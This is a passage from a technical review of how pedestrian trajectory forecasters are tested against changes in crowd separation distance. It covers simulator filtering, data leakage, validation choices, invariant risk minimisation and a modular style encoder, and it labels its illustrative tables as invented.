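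Thresholds like these can affect some styles more than others. For example, two agents might approach head-on at 1 m/s each, start to turn when they are 6 metres apart, and pass each other 3 seconds later, just as the prediction ends. A straight-line extrapolation misses the final position by 0.35 metres if the added separation is 0.1 metres, by 0.45 if it is 0.3, and by 0.55 if it is 0.5. The TrajNet++ rule would keep the encounter only when the added separation is 0.5 metres and class it as linear otherwise, although the agents avoid each other in all three cases. Liu and colleagues trained their forecasters on these three separation distances. They don't mention any filtering, so their data may not have this problem.

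The next filter removes scenes that are too sensitive to initial conditions, which can happen in ORCA when several agents meet near one point. Kothari and colleagues add a small random error to all agents' positions at the point of observation, rerun ORCA from there, and repeat this several times. They drop the scene if even one rerun has a large ADE compared with the original future. Their five-agent illustration uses 20 reruns and errors of at most 0.01 (presumably metres) along each axis. They don't give the ADE cut-off.

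It is reasonable to drop such scenes because, if moving one person by a centimetre sends three people round the other side, a forecaster's error is mostly luck. But near-ties also occur on real pavements, and a local habit of keeping right matters most when nothing else favours either side. A dataset without near-ties would be poorly suited to testing for that habit, even if the researcher had added it to the simulator.

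Kretz (2012), in *Multi-Directional Flow as Touch-Stone to Assess Models of Pedestrian Dynamics*, treats this kind of instability as an advantage. His layout is symmetric, but in a single run the whole crowd's movement becomes left-handed or right-handed, and over 1,000 runs the two balance out. Small differences between parameter settings grow as the symmetry breaks, so the layout is a very sensitive test of those settings. If ORCA behaves similarly on a circle, the sensitivity filter may remove the scenes in which a different separation distance would have had the largest effect. The forecaster's error on the remaining scenes would then understate the effect of the style shift.

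Finally, Kothari and colleagues removed scenes with sharp, unrealistic turns, again without giving a cut-off. ORCA can produce such turns because it lets an agent change velocity in a single step, whereas the students in Beijing adjusted theirs gradually.

### How filtering can undo the control

If a filter rejects more scenes in one style than in another, the resulting environments differ in their mix of scenes as well as in style.

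The sensitivity filter could easily remove more scenes with a large added separation than with a small one. Suppose that a centimetre of noise makes the head-on pair pass on the other side. With an added separation of 0.1 metres, each agent's new path is 0.70 metres from its original path by the time the agents pass, and the average difference over the 3 seconds since the turn is 0.35 metres. With 0.5 metres, these distances are 1.08 and 0.54 metres. An ADE cut-off of 0.4 metres would keep the first scene and drop the second, although both are equally unstable. A limit on sharp turns could have the same effect. If the pair reacts only at 3 metres, each agent turns by 13.5 degrees at the small separation and by 21.5 degrees at the large one, so a limit of 20 degrees would remove only the scene with the large separation.

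Requiring every rerun to agree amplifies these differences. If each rerun diverges with probability $p$, independently of the others, a scene passes all 20 with probability $(1-p)^{20}$, which is 82% when $p$ is 1% and 36% when $p$ is 5%.

The bias could also go the other way. Agents with a larger separation distance react earlier, so they may already have settled on a side by the end of the observed past, when the filter adds its noise. Only a count of the rejected scenes would show which effect is stronger.

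The next table gives an invented example with 10,000 starts per style, half with 4 agents and half with 6. The forecaster's average error is 0.10 metres on every 4-agent scene and 0.20 metres on every 6-agent scene, whatever the separation distance.

| Added separation (m) | 4-agent scenes kept | 6-agent scenes kept | Share with 6 agents | ADE over kept scenes (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 47% | 0.147 |
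| 0.5 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 27% | 0.127 |

The forecaster's error is lower at a separation of 0.5 metres only because the filter removed more of the difficult scenes. If the larger separation had raised the error by 0.02 metres, the two effects would have cancelled and the style shift would have seemed harmless. Generating extra scenes until each style has the same total doesn't help, because it doesn't change the share of difficult scenes in each style.

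One solution is to run each start in every style and keep it only if it passes the filters in all of them. If every start that survives at 0.5 metres also survives at 0.1, this leaves 5,500 scenes per style and an error of 0.127 in both. But the strictest style then determines the whole dataset, so it will contain fewer crowded scenes than the researcher planned.

### Checking that only the setting changed

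Liu and colleagues report the nominal separation distances and the number of trajectories for each style. They don't report the number of agents per scene, whether the styles share starting positions, or the resulting separations, speeds and densities. Their code is public, so a reader could probably work out some of this. The checks below are inferences from how the simulator and the filters work, not an established standard.

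- Every style should use the same starting positions and goals. It is safest to save these to a file, because reusing a random seed can fail if the program also draws random numbers during the run. The starts must suit the largest separation as well. If a program adds 0.8 metres to each agent's radius of 0.3, two agents who start 2 metres apart already overlap by 0.2 metres and will move apart before they do anything else.

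- The researcher should measure the smallest gap between agents in each scene, since ORCA lets them come closer than the setting when the centre is too crowded. In other scenes nobody comes close enough for the setting to matter. The measurement has to use the simulator's own short time steps. With positions 0.4 seconds apart, a head-on pair whose centres pass at 0.70 metres can appear to pass at 0.81, and that error is as large as the difference between a separation of 0.3 and one of 0.4.

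- A dataset's documentation should give the number of scenes that each filter rejected in each style, along with the number of agents in the scenes that survived.

- Preferred speed, number of agents and circle size should be the same in every style. The resulting speeds and densities will still differ somewhat, because agents who need more room slow down or detour near the centre, and this is part of the style. Xiao and colleagues track the group's average speed and average distance from the centre over time, and both measures would work here. In their experiments, larger groups walked more slowly and stayed farther from the centre. A larger separation distance probably has a similar effect, so a forecaster might respond to it as it would to a bigger crowd. An extra environment with more agents and the original separation distance would show whether the two produce the same errors.

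- It also helps to generate one style twice from different random starts and compare the forecaster's error on the two sets. If these errors differ by 0.01 metres, a difference of 0.01 metres between two styles is no evidence that the style matters.

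## Separating training, validation and test environments

The main dataset for testing forecasters against changes in separation distance comes from Liu and colleagues. It has eight environments, with minimum distances from 0.1 to 0.8 metres in steps of 0.1. Each contains 10,000 trajectories for training, 3,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, according to Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues, who reused the dataset. That makes 144,000 trajectories in total, though neither paper explains whether a trajectory is one agent's path or a whole scene. The validation data are for choosing between versions of a model, for instance by deciding when to stop training, so that the test data can stay untouched until the end.

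Both groups trained on distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres, which gives 30,000 training trajectories. A test on new trajectories at one of these distances is in-distribution. An interpolation test uses an unseen distance between two training values, and an extrapolation test uses one outside the training range.

| Distance (m) | Role | Gap to nearest training distance (m) | Liu and colleagues | Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues |
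|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Training, in-distribution test | 0 | Tested (in an average) | Tested |
| 0.2 | Interpolation | 0.1 | Not tested | Tested |
| 0.3 | Training, in-distribution test | 0 | Tested (in an average) | Tested |
| 0.4 | Interpolation | 0.1 | Tested | Tested |
| 0.5 | Training, in-distribution test | 0 | Tested (in an average) | Tested |
| 0.6 | Extrapolation | 0.1 | Tested | Tested |
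| 0.7 | Extrapolation | 0.2 | Tested (appendix) | Tested |
| 0.8 | Extrapolation | 0.3 | Tested (appendix) | Tested |

The most useful comparison is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres, because both are 0.1 metres from the nearest training distance but only 0.6 is outside the training range. The interpolation tests are mild, since every unseen distance inside the range is within 0.1 metres of a training distance.

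*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the same distinction to simulator parameters for agents that learn by trial and error. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied it to images in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, training over 2,000 models to estimate properties such as an object's size. When the true value was outside the training range, the models mostly predicted a value inside it. Interpolation also reduced accuracy on their most realistic images, but hardly at all on one set of simple coloured shapes.

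Schott and colleagues measured this pull towards familiar values by dividing the guess's distance from the training mean by the true value's distance from that mean. The same ratio could work for a forecaster. The mean of the three training distances is 0.3 metres. If the true distance is 0.8 metres but the forecaster's predicted paths leave gaps that would suit 0.5 metres, the ratio is (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4. A forecaster that extrapolated correctly would score 1.

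### Splitting by trajectory and by environment

The dataset is split both by trajectory and by environment. Splitting by trajectory divides the data within one environment, so the 5,000 test trajectories at 0.3 metres show whether a forecaster can predict new encounters in a familiar style. Splitting by environment keeps all trajectories at one distance out of training, so the 5,000 test trajectories at 0.4 metres show whether it can predict encounters in an unfamiliar style.

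A researcher needs to measure the error both at 0.4 and on new trajectories at 0.3. If the error at 0.4 is high, the forecaster may have memorised its training trajectories, in which case it will do just as badly on new ones at 0.3. Shuffling all eight environments together and splitting at random would be worse still, because every distance would appear in training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, states more generally that a split has to withhold whatever factor the claim is about.

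### How test data leak into training

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. It draws on 20 reviews from 17 fields. All the reviews found leakage, and together they identified errors affecting 329 papers.

In trajectory data, leakage often comes from overlapping windows. An agent that crosses a circle of radius 10 metres at 1 m/s takes 20 seconds, which gives about 50 recorded positions. A forecasting example needs 20 of them (8 past and 12 future). Sliding the window one step at a time produces 31 examples, each sharing 19 positions with the next. If a researcher shuffles these examples before splitting them, the forecaster will have trained on nearly all the futures it is tested on. On a circle of radius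 4 metres, the same agent leaves only about 20 positions, enough for one window, so this problem mostly disappears.

*Protocol before progress* (2026) measured how much a forecaster's error falls when the same ships appear on both sides of the split. It retrained TrAISformer, a neural forecaster, on the same pool of windows, first with each ship on only one side and then with windows assigned at random. The error one hour ahead was 2.23 kilometres with the strict split and 1.64 with the random one. Relative to a constant-velocity forecast, this is an improvement of 23%, and it comes only from the overlap in ships. Ships repeat their routes, unlike agents with random starting points, so the effect could be smaller in simulated crowds.

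The usual remedy is to split the recordings before cutting them into windows. *AeroCast* (2026), which forecasts the paths of flying obstacles, assigns each whole recording to either training or validation. In a crowd simulation, the equivalent is to keep all agents from one run in the same set. If agent A's path is in the training set and agent B's is in the test set, the training data already shows which way A stepped aside, and therefore where B had room to pass.

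This is still too weak if the researcher runs the same starting layout more than once. Reruns with a centimetre of noise are often nearly identical to the original, as are runs of one layout at similar separation distances. In the earlier head-on encounter, each agent has moved 0.44 metres sideways by the time they pass if the added separation is 0.3 metres, and 0.49 metres if it is 0.4. A forecaster that had memorised the 0.3-metre run would be only 5 centimetres off at 0.4 metres, even if it had learned nothing about how separation affects paths.

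*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) addresses the same problem in Rotated MNIST, a benchmark in which each domain shows handwritten digits at a different angle. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits for every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as leaking test data, so they gave each domain its own digits. Giving each crowd style its own starting layouts would also remove the leak, but it would lose the matched layouts that make the styles comparable.

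Splitting the layouts before running the simulations avoids the leak and keeps the matching. A researcher could generate 18,000 layouts, reserve 10,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, and then run each one at all eight distances. No test layout would appear in training at any distance, and the tests at 0.4 and 0.6 would still use the same 5,000 starts. Liu and colleagues do not state whether their environments share layouts, so it is unclear whether their results contain this kind of leak.

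Even a clean split leaves the test examples dependent on one another. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that windows with 75% overlap give about four times as many test rows as separate windows, but not four times as many independent tests. If the 5,000 test trajectories were single paths from runs with five agents, they would come from only 1,000 runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of agents in the same run, the effective number of tests would be

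$$\frac{5000}{1 + (5-1)\times 0.5} \approx 1667$$

and the uncertainty in the average error would be 1.7 times what a naive calculation gives. The ± values that Liu and colleagues publish don't cover this, because they describe variation between five training runs with different random seeds.

### Which data may choose the settings

A developer needs validation data to choose a learning rate, a stopping point and, for some methods, the weight $\lambda$ of a penalty. Under a distribution shift, it isn't obvious where that data should come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three options, using nine training methods on seven image benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) over the seven benchmarks. It also gives the accuracy of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method behind Liu and colleagues' penalty, on one of them, Colored MNIST.

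| Source of validation data | What it assumes | ERM, average accuracy (%) | IRM on Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | Test data resemble training data | 67.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | Training and test domains come from one wider population | 63.8 | 36.3 |
| The test domain itself ("oracle") | Labelled test-domain data are available | 68.9 | 70.2 |

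In the IRM column, accuracy nearly doubles between the second row and the third, although the method, benchmark and range of settings are the same in every row. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for handling new domains is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings. They also found that none of the other eight methods beat ERM by more than one point on average, whichever option they used.

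They don't accept oracle selection as valid benchmarking. They ask researchers to label such results clearly and to limit access to the test domain. In their own experiments, they allowed at most 20 evaluations on the test domain per method, with no early stopping.

Leaving out a domain did worst, but that result depends heavily on Colored MNIST, where ERM's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. That drop accounts for about four fifths of the 3.2-point fall in ERM's average accuracy across all seven benchmarks. On the other six, its accuracy fell by less than one point on average.

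Held-out data from the training domains are the most common choice for validation. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, reserves 20% of each training domain and uses no target data for any decision. This prevents leakage, but it can favour the wrong setting when a method gives up some accuracy on familiar data to do better on unfamiliar data.

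Liu and colleagues gave the forecaster an artificial noise reading that rises with the curvature of a person's path, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. The training values of $\alpha$ were 1, 2, 4 and 8. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues reran this experiment with several penalty weights on the held-out ETH scene. At $\alpha = 8$, the ADE was 0.80 metres with ordinary training and 0.91 metres with the best penalty weight. At $\alpha = 64$, it was 2.68 metres with ordinary training and 1.27 metres with a penalty weight of 3. Someone validating at the training noise levels would therefore probably have rejected the penalty, even though it halves the error at the strongest noise.

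*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) measured how much performance can be lost by validating on the training domains instead of the target. For each training run, it compared the saved version that looked best on the training domains with the one that was best on the target. Validation on the training domains recovered only about 53% of the available gain in one setting and 26% in another. One network was 1.03 points worse than ordinary training when selected on the training domains but 2.80 points better when selected on the target, so the source of the validation data determined which method looked better.

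*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) defends selecting models on the test domain when the relation between input and correct output changes, as it does in a style shift. It argues that validation on the training domains will then select models badly, and that labelling a few test samples is feasible in practice. The first argument is convincing, but once someone has used data from 0.6 metres to choose a forecaster's settings, that distance is no longer unseen, and the forecaster's score there shouldn't be compared with those of forecasters tuned without such data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses held-out training-domain data for selection to prevent leakage, but concedes that these data may not be the best guide.

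A validation set with its own shift avoids part of the dilemma. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts in real data, uses validation domains that differ from both the training and the test domains. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) creates the shift by altering ordinary validation images, and the methods selected this way reached over 98% of oracle performance on average. With a simulator, the researcher can generate another environment. In the existing dataset, the researcher could use the 0.2-metre environment to choose settings for the test at 0.4 metres, and the 0.6-metre environment to choose settings for the tests at 0.7 and 0.8. The errors at 0.2 and 0.6 metres would then no longer count as test results.

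### Leaving out one of three distances

A researcher who wants to use only the three training distances can leave out one at a time. Each choice rehearses a different problem.

| Left out (m) | Trained on (m) | What it rehearses | Nearest real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.5 | Extrapolation to a smaller distance | None |
| 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.5 | Interpolation | 0.2 and 0.4, with half the gap |
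| 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.3 | Extrapolation to a larger distance | 0.7, with the same gap |

The standard procedure averages the three errors, which can lead to the wrong choice here. In an invented example, a weak penalty gives errors of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.20 metres when the environments at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres are left out in turn, and a strong penalty gives 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. The averages are 0.127 and 0.130, so the procedure selects the weak penalty. Its lower average comes mostly from extrapolating downwards, which none of the tests require. The tests are at 0.6 to 0.8 metres, so the relevant error is the one with 0.5 left out, which is lower for the strong penalty.

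A choice based on one rehearsal is noisier, so it needs several random seeds. The developer also has to retrain on all three distances afterwards, and the best setting for two distances may not be the best for three. The computing time is manageable. Liu and colleagues report about an hour per training run on one graphics processor, so testing six penalty weights with three left-out distances and five seeds would take about 90 hours.

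### What the two papers disclose

For their noise experiments, Liu and colleagues report a grid search over penalty weights from 0.001 to 100. For the separation-distance experiments, they say they tuned each module's learning rate separately, and they list the resulting values and a fixed number of passes through the data for each training stage. They don't say which validation data they used to choose any of these settings. The 3,000 validation trajectories in each training environment are the natural candidates for the learning rates. The omission matters more for the penalty weight, because the weights rank so differently at familiar and unfamiliar noise levels. It leaves open the possibility that they tuned on test data, though it isn't evidence that they did.

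Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues trained for a fixed 250 passes and likewise state no rule for choosing settings. They also compared versions of their model on the 0.6-metre test environment. A version without one component had a lower error there than the default, but they kept the default as their main model. If they had switched because of that comparison, the 0.6-metre environment would have become a validation environment.

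### Zero-shot and low-shot tests

In a zero-shot test, the forecaster gets no data from the new environment before its error is measured. A low-shot test allows a small amount for adaptation. Both groups fine-tuned a forecaster on 64 to 384 samples (one to six batches of 64) for a distance outside the training range. Liu and colleagues used a distance of 0.6 metres.

The samples used for adaptation must not reappear in the final test. If 384 of the 5,000 test trajectories were used for adaptation and the forecaster memorised them perfectly, its average error would fall by about 7.7% even if it did no better on the rest. This is easy to avoid because the dataset has 10,000 separate training trajectories for each new environment. Neither paper specifies where its adaptation samples came from.

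Fine-tuning also requires choosing a learning rate and a stopping point. If a researcher adapts a forecaster on 64 samples but uses the target environment's 3,000 validation trajectories to decide when to stop, the adaptation has used 3,064 target samples. *Physical AI* recommends counting all target data used for adaptation towards a declared budget.

Data from the test environment can also reach a model without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' modular forecaster has a separate encoder that takes one or more long sequences from the current environment and extracts their style. If the tests at 0.4 and 0.6 metres supplied sequences from those same distances, as the design implies, the modular forecaster had information that the ordinary one lacked. Such a test is zero-shot only in the sense that the model's weights stay fixed. A researcher could find out how much of the advantage comes from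 the extra data by giving the ordinary forecaster the same sequences as input.

### A reference model for every distance

Both groups found higher errors beyond 0.5 metres than at the training distances. Some of that rise could occur without distribution shift, because larger separations may be harder for every model to predict. Even straight-line extrapolation, which uses no training data, has larger errors in the head-on encounter as the separation grows. But larger separations may also make prediction easier in one way, since agents react sooner and reveal more of their intentions in the observed past.

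*WILDS* uses the task of finding wheat heads in photographs to illustrate the general problem, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, a model will find a smaller share of the heads there even if it was trained on images of those fields. To isolate the effect of the shift, *WILDS* recommends keeping the test set fixed and comparing the original model with one trained on data from the test distribution.

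For a separation distance $d$, let $E_{\text{three}}(d)$ be the error of the forecaster trained on 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres, and $E_d(d)$ the error of a reference model trained only on $d$. The quantity of interest is the gap on the same test trajectories:

$$G(d) = E_{\text{three}}(d) - E_d(d)$$

The next table uses invented errors.

| Distance (m) | Three-distance forecaster, ADE (m) | Same-distance reference, ADE (m) | Gap (m) |
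|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The three-distance forecaster's error doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 when the distance increases from 0.3 to 0.8 metres. The reference error also rises, by 0.06, so the larger distance is harder even for a model trained only on that distance. Only the remaining 0.04 of the increase might be due to the shift.

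The gap between the three-distance forecaster and the reference is already 0.02 at 0.3 metres, although that distance was in the forecaster's training set. The reference was trained on only one style, while the three-distance forecaster has to infer the style from 3.2 seconds of movement. Training distances therefore need reference models as well. Without them, a researcher could blame a style's absence from training for error that comes from having to infer the style.

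The training sets should also be the same size. A reference forecaster trained on 10,000 trajectories may do worse than it would with 30,000, the number the main forecaster had, and this would make the shift look less harmful than it is. The researcher can either simulate 20,000 more at each distance or cut the main forecaster's set to 10,000. *WILDS* had too little test-domain data to train on that alone, so where possible it trained on a mixture of the original and test distributions. The equivalent here would be 7,500 trajectories from each of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 metres. This is a useful additional check because it shows whether one model can handle the new distance along with the old ones.

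Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues report results for a reference model trained and tested at the same distance, although the dataset contains 10,000 training trajectories at every distance. Training eight such models with five seeds each would take roughly 40 hours on one graphics processor, at about an hour per run.

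## What forecasters did when the separation distance changed

Both groups that used the separation-distance dataset reported early results on small models. Liu and colleagues tested a variant of PECNet built entirely from multilayer perceptrons, the simplest common type of neural network. PECNet is an older forecaster that predicts where a person will end up and uses that to predict the path. They trained each version five times with different random seeds on distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres. With ordinary training (ERM), the ADE was 0.113 metres on new trajectories at the training distances and 0.112 metres at a distance of 0.4 metres. It rose to 0.192 at 0.6 metres, 0.246 at 0.7 and 0.309 at 0.8.

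The error stayed the same inside the training range, but it was 70% higher at 0.6 metres and 2.7 times as high at 0.8. Liu and colleagues write that ERM has much larger errors on the unseen test sets than on the training ones, which is true at 0.6 metres but not at 0.4. They trained no reference model at the test distances, so harder trajectories may also account for some of the rise beyond 0.5 metres.

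### Why 0.4 metres cost nothing

A forecaster that ignored the separation distance could still have a flat error between training distances, so a flat error doesn't show that the forecaster can interpolate or has learned how paths change with distance. In the earlier head-on encounter, each agent shifts sideways by 0.35, 0.44 or 0.54 metres at the three training distances. A forecaster that can't tell the styles apart minimises its squared error by predicting about 0.44 metres every time.

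| Separation distance (m) | True sideways shift (m) | Error of a fixed 0.44 m prediction (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (training) | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 (training) | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

The fixed prediction is wrong by 0.06 metres on average at the training distances and by 0.05 metres at a separation distance of 0.4 metres. Its error grows steadily beyond 0.5 metres. ERM's errors follow the same pattern. The average over the training distances includes 0.1 and 0.5 metres, which are both farther from the middle of the training range than 0.4 is.

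Liu and colleagues also think that ordinary training averages the styles. If so, 0.4 metres is a poor distance for testing how well ERM interpolates. Separate errors for the three training distances would help check the averaging explanation, because an averaging forecaster should do best at 0.3 metres, but the paper gives only the mean error across them.

### A penalty on disagreement between environments

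Liu and colleagues' first remedy is a penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The forecaster has an encoder $\phi$, which turns the observed past into features, and a decoder $g$, which turns the features into a predicted path. As the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) explains, IRM differs from ERM in requiring a single decoder to be optimal in every environment. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$ and $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of training environments, the exact problem is

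$$\min_{\phi,\, g}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(\phi, g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \in \underset{g^*}{\arg\min}\, R^e(\phi, g^*) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

The constraint means that retraining the decoder on any one environment wouldn't lower the error there. This is hard to enforce directly because it nests one optimisation inside another. Liu and colleagues therefore use a penalty, an approach that *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) derives in detail:

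$$\min_{\phi,\, g}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \Big[ R^e(\phi, g) + \lambda\, \lVert \nabla_g R^e(\phi, g) \rVert_2^2 \Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_g R^e$ measures how the error in environment $e$ would change if the decoder changed slightly, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the decoder multiplies a single feature by $w$ to predict how far someone turns. The true turn equals the feature in environment A and half the feature in B. If the feature has the same average size in both, ERM settles on $w = 0.75$. At that value, a higher $w$ would reduce the error in A but increase it in B, and the two gradients cancel in the pooled average. The penalty squares each gradient before adding, so they no longer cancel. If another feature has the same relation to the turn in both environments, the encoder can reduce the penalty by extracting it.

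Separation distance offers no such substitute, because the correct path does depend on it. In the head-on example, if the decoder outputs a fixed sidestep $g$ when the true one is $y_e$, the squared loss is $(g - y_e)^2$ and its gradient is $2(g - y_e)$. The penalty is the square of that gradient, which is four times the loss. The objective is then the ERM objective multiplied by $1 + 4\lambda$, so the best prediction remains 0.44 metres however large $\lambda$ is.

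The measured errors agree with this simple case. With the penalty alone, the ADE was 0.115 metres at the training distances, 0.114 at 0.4 metres, 0.191 at 0.6 and 0.309 at 0.8, almost the same as with ERM. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's tendency to discard style, but it is more likely that neither version used the style much. If ERM had used it and the penalty had removed it, the error should have gone up. The penalty made the results more consistent across seeds, with a spread of ±0.011 at 0.8 metres compared with ±0.025 for ERM.

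There are also general doubts about whether the penalty produces invariance. The usual version takes the gradient with respect to a single multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows that for squared error, a zero gradient then guarantees that the multiplier is optimal. Liu and colleagues' formula uses the gradient with respect to the whole decoder. Requiring that gradient to be zero is demanding, but it doesn't guarantee that the decoder is optimal, because a neural network's loss can be flat at points that aren't minima.

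*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a classifier that has a very small IRM penalty and matches the ideal invariant classifier on nearly all of the training data, but behaves as if ERM had produced it on nearly all data from a sufficiently distant environment. This proves that such classifiers exist, but it doesn't show that training will find one. However, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that the most widely used form of the penalty doesn't reliably achieve invariance, and *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as generalising poorly in both theory and experiments.

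Researchers still use the penalty in work on road users' motion. *CARE* (2026) applies a version of it when learning features for predicting what road users intend to do, but cautions that this doesn't prove the features are causal or invariant.

### A second encoder for the style

Liu and colleagues' modular network handles style separately. It keeps the encoder $\phi$ for what is common to all environments and adds an encoder $\psi$ for the style. For an observed past $x$ and style observations $o$ from the same environment, the prediction $\hat{y}$ is

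$$z = \phi(x), \qquad c = \psi(o), \qquad \tilde{z} = f(z, c) + z, \qquad \hat{y} = g(\tilde{z})$$

The style observations are one or more long sequences in which the style is fully visible, for instance because the agents have already passed each other. If there are several sequences, the network can average their style vectors $c$. The style modulator $f$ is a small network that turns the common features and the style into a correction. If the correction is zero, $\tilde{z}$ equals $z$ and the style does not affect the prediction.

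Liu and colleagues train the style encoder with a contrastive loss, which rewards similar outputs for scenes from the same environment and dissimilar outputs for scenes from different ones. A small extra network $h$ first converts each style vector into an embedding $p$. For two scenes $i$ and $j$ from the same environment, the loss is

$$L_{\text{style}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(p_i, p_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \mathbb{1}_{[k = j \ \text{or}\ e_k \neq e_i]}\, \exp(\text{sim}(p_i, p_k)/\tau)}$$

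Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences count. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ keeps scene $j$ and all scenes from other environments in the sum. (The sentence after the formula in the paper describes the indicator as selecting scenes from the same environment, which contradicts the formula and is probably a slip.)

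For example, with $\tau = 0.5$, a scene at 0.3 metres might have a similarity of 0.9 with another scene at 0.3 metres, 0.1 with a scene at 0.1 metres, and 0.3 with a scene at 0.5 metres. The loss is then 0.41. If the similarity between the two scenes at 0.3 metres fell to 0.3, the loss would rise to 0.98.

The loss depends on whether two scenes come from the same environment, not on how much their separation distances differ, so it makes no distinction between a pair at 0.1 and 0.3 metres and a pair at 0.1 and 0.5. It doesn't require the embeddings to lie in order of distance, and a scene at 0.8 metres could be embedded anywhere, including next to scenes at 0.1. The forecasting loss also shapes the style encoder and may impose some order, but it too uses only the three training distances. This could be one reason why the network has trouble extrapolating even when it can observe the new style.

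The paper's main text and appendix describe the training schedule differently. In the main text, Liu and colleagues train $\phi$ and $g$ with the invariance penalty, then $\psi$ and $h$ with the contrastive loss, and finally everything except $\phi$ on the forecasting and contrastive losses together. The appendix lists four stages of 100, 50, 20 and 300 passes through the data, and the last stage trains the entire model. If that includes $\phi$, the penalty affects only the starting point of the longest stage, and $\phi$ may lose some of its invariance during those 300 passes.

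### Where the improvement comes from

The next table gives all of Liu and colleagues' style-shift errors, with their spread over the five seeds.

| Method | Training distances | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.7 m | 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.113 ± 0.004 | 0.112 ± 0.003 | 0.192 ± 0.013 | 0.246 ± 0.020 | 0.309 ± 0.025 |
| Penalty only | 0.115 ± 0.005 | 0.114 ± 0.004 | 0.191 ± 0.007 | 0.245 ± 0.009 | 0.309 ± 0.011 |
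| Modular only | 0.063 ± 0.005 | 0.070 ± 0.006 | 0.112 ± 0.004 | 0.169 ± 0.011 | 0.242 ± 0.020 |
| Full method (both) | 0.065 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.107 ± 0.007 | 0.156 ± 0.013 | 0.221 ± 0.020 |

The full method has a lower error than ERM at every separation distance, by far more than the spread between seeds. It is less clear that it copes better with the shift. Between the training distances and 0.6 metres, the error rises by 0.079 metres for ERM and 0.042 metres for the full method, but the percentage increases are similar, at 70% and 65%. From 0.6 to 0.8 metres, even the increases in metres are nearly equal, at 0.117 for ERM and 0.114 for the full method.

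The full method's advantage over ERM is nearly constant at the three extrapolation distances, at 0.085, 0.090 and 0.088 metres. As a share of ERM's error, it falls from 44% at 0.6 metres to 28% at 0.8. Liu and colleagues conclude, however, that the method's improvement grows as the test distance gets farther from the training range.

The full method's advantage over the modular network alone grows with the separation distance, from 0.005 metres at a distance of 0.6 metres to 0.013 at 0.7 and 0.021 at 0.8. The evidence for this trend is weak. If the ± values are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference at 0.8 metres is about 0.013, so a gap of 0.021 could easily be due to chance. The other two gaps do little to confirm the trend because they come from the same trained networks.

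The modular network improves most clearly on ERM at the separation distances used in training, where its error is 44% lower. This suggests much of the benefit comes from the style observations, which ERM doesn't get. The architecture and the staged training may also help, but the experiment changes all three together.

A researcher could separate the effects of the style encoder and the separate modules by giving the trained network misleading style observations. If its error at 0.3 metres rose sharply when the observations came from crowds at 0.1 metres, that would show that the network relies on them. The researcher could also give an ordinary forecaster the separation distance as an extra input. If that forecaster matched the modular network at the training distances, the style encoder would be useful for finding the distance, but the separate modules wouldn't be needed to use it.

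Using the extra information is legitimate in practice, since a delivery robot that has spent a morning in a square can record people passing each other and use those recordings later. But because the forecaster had this information, the result is evidence for collecting local observations and only weak evidence for the causal design.

Even when the style encoder receives sequences in which agents keep 0.8 metres apart, the full method's error at that distance is 3.4 times its error at the training distances. Neither the modulator nor the decoder has learned to handle that style.

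### Adapting with a few hundred trajectories

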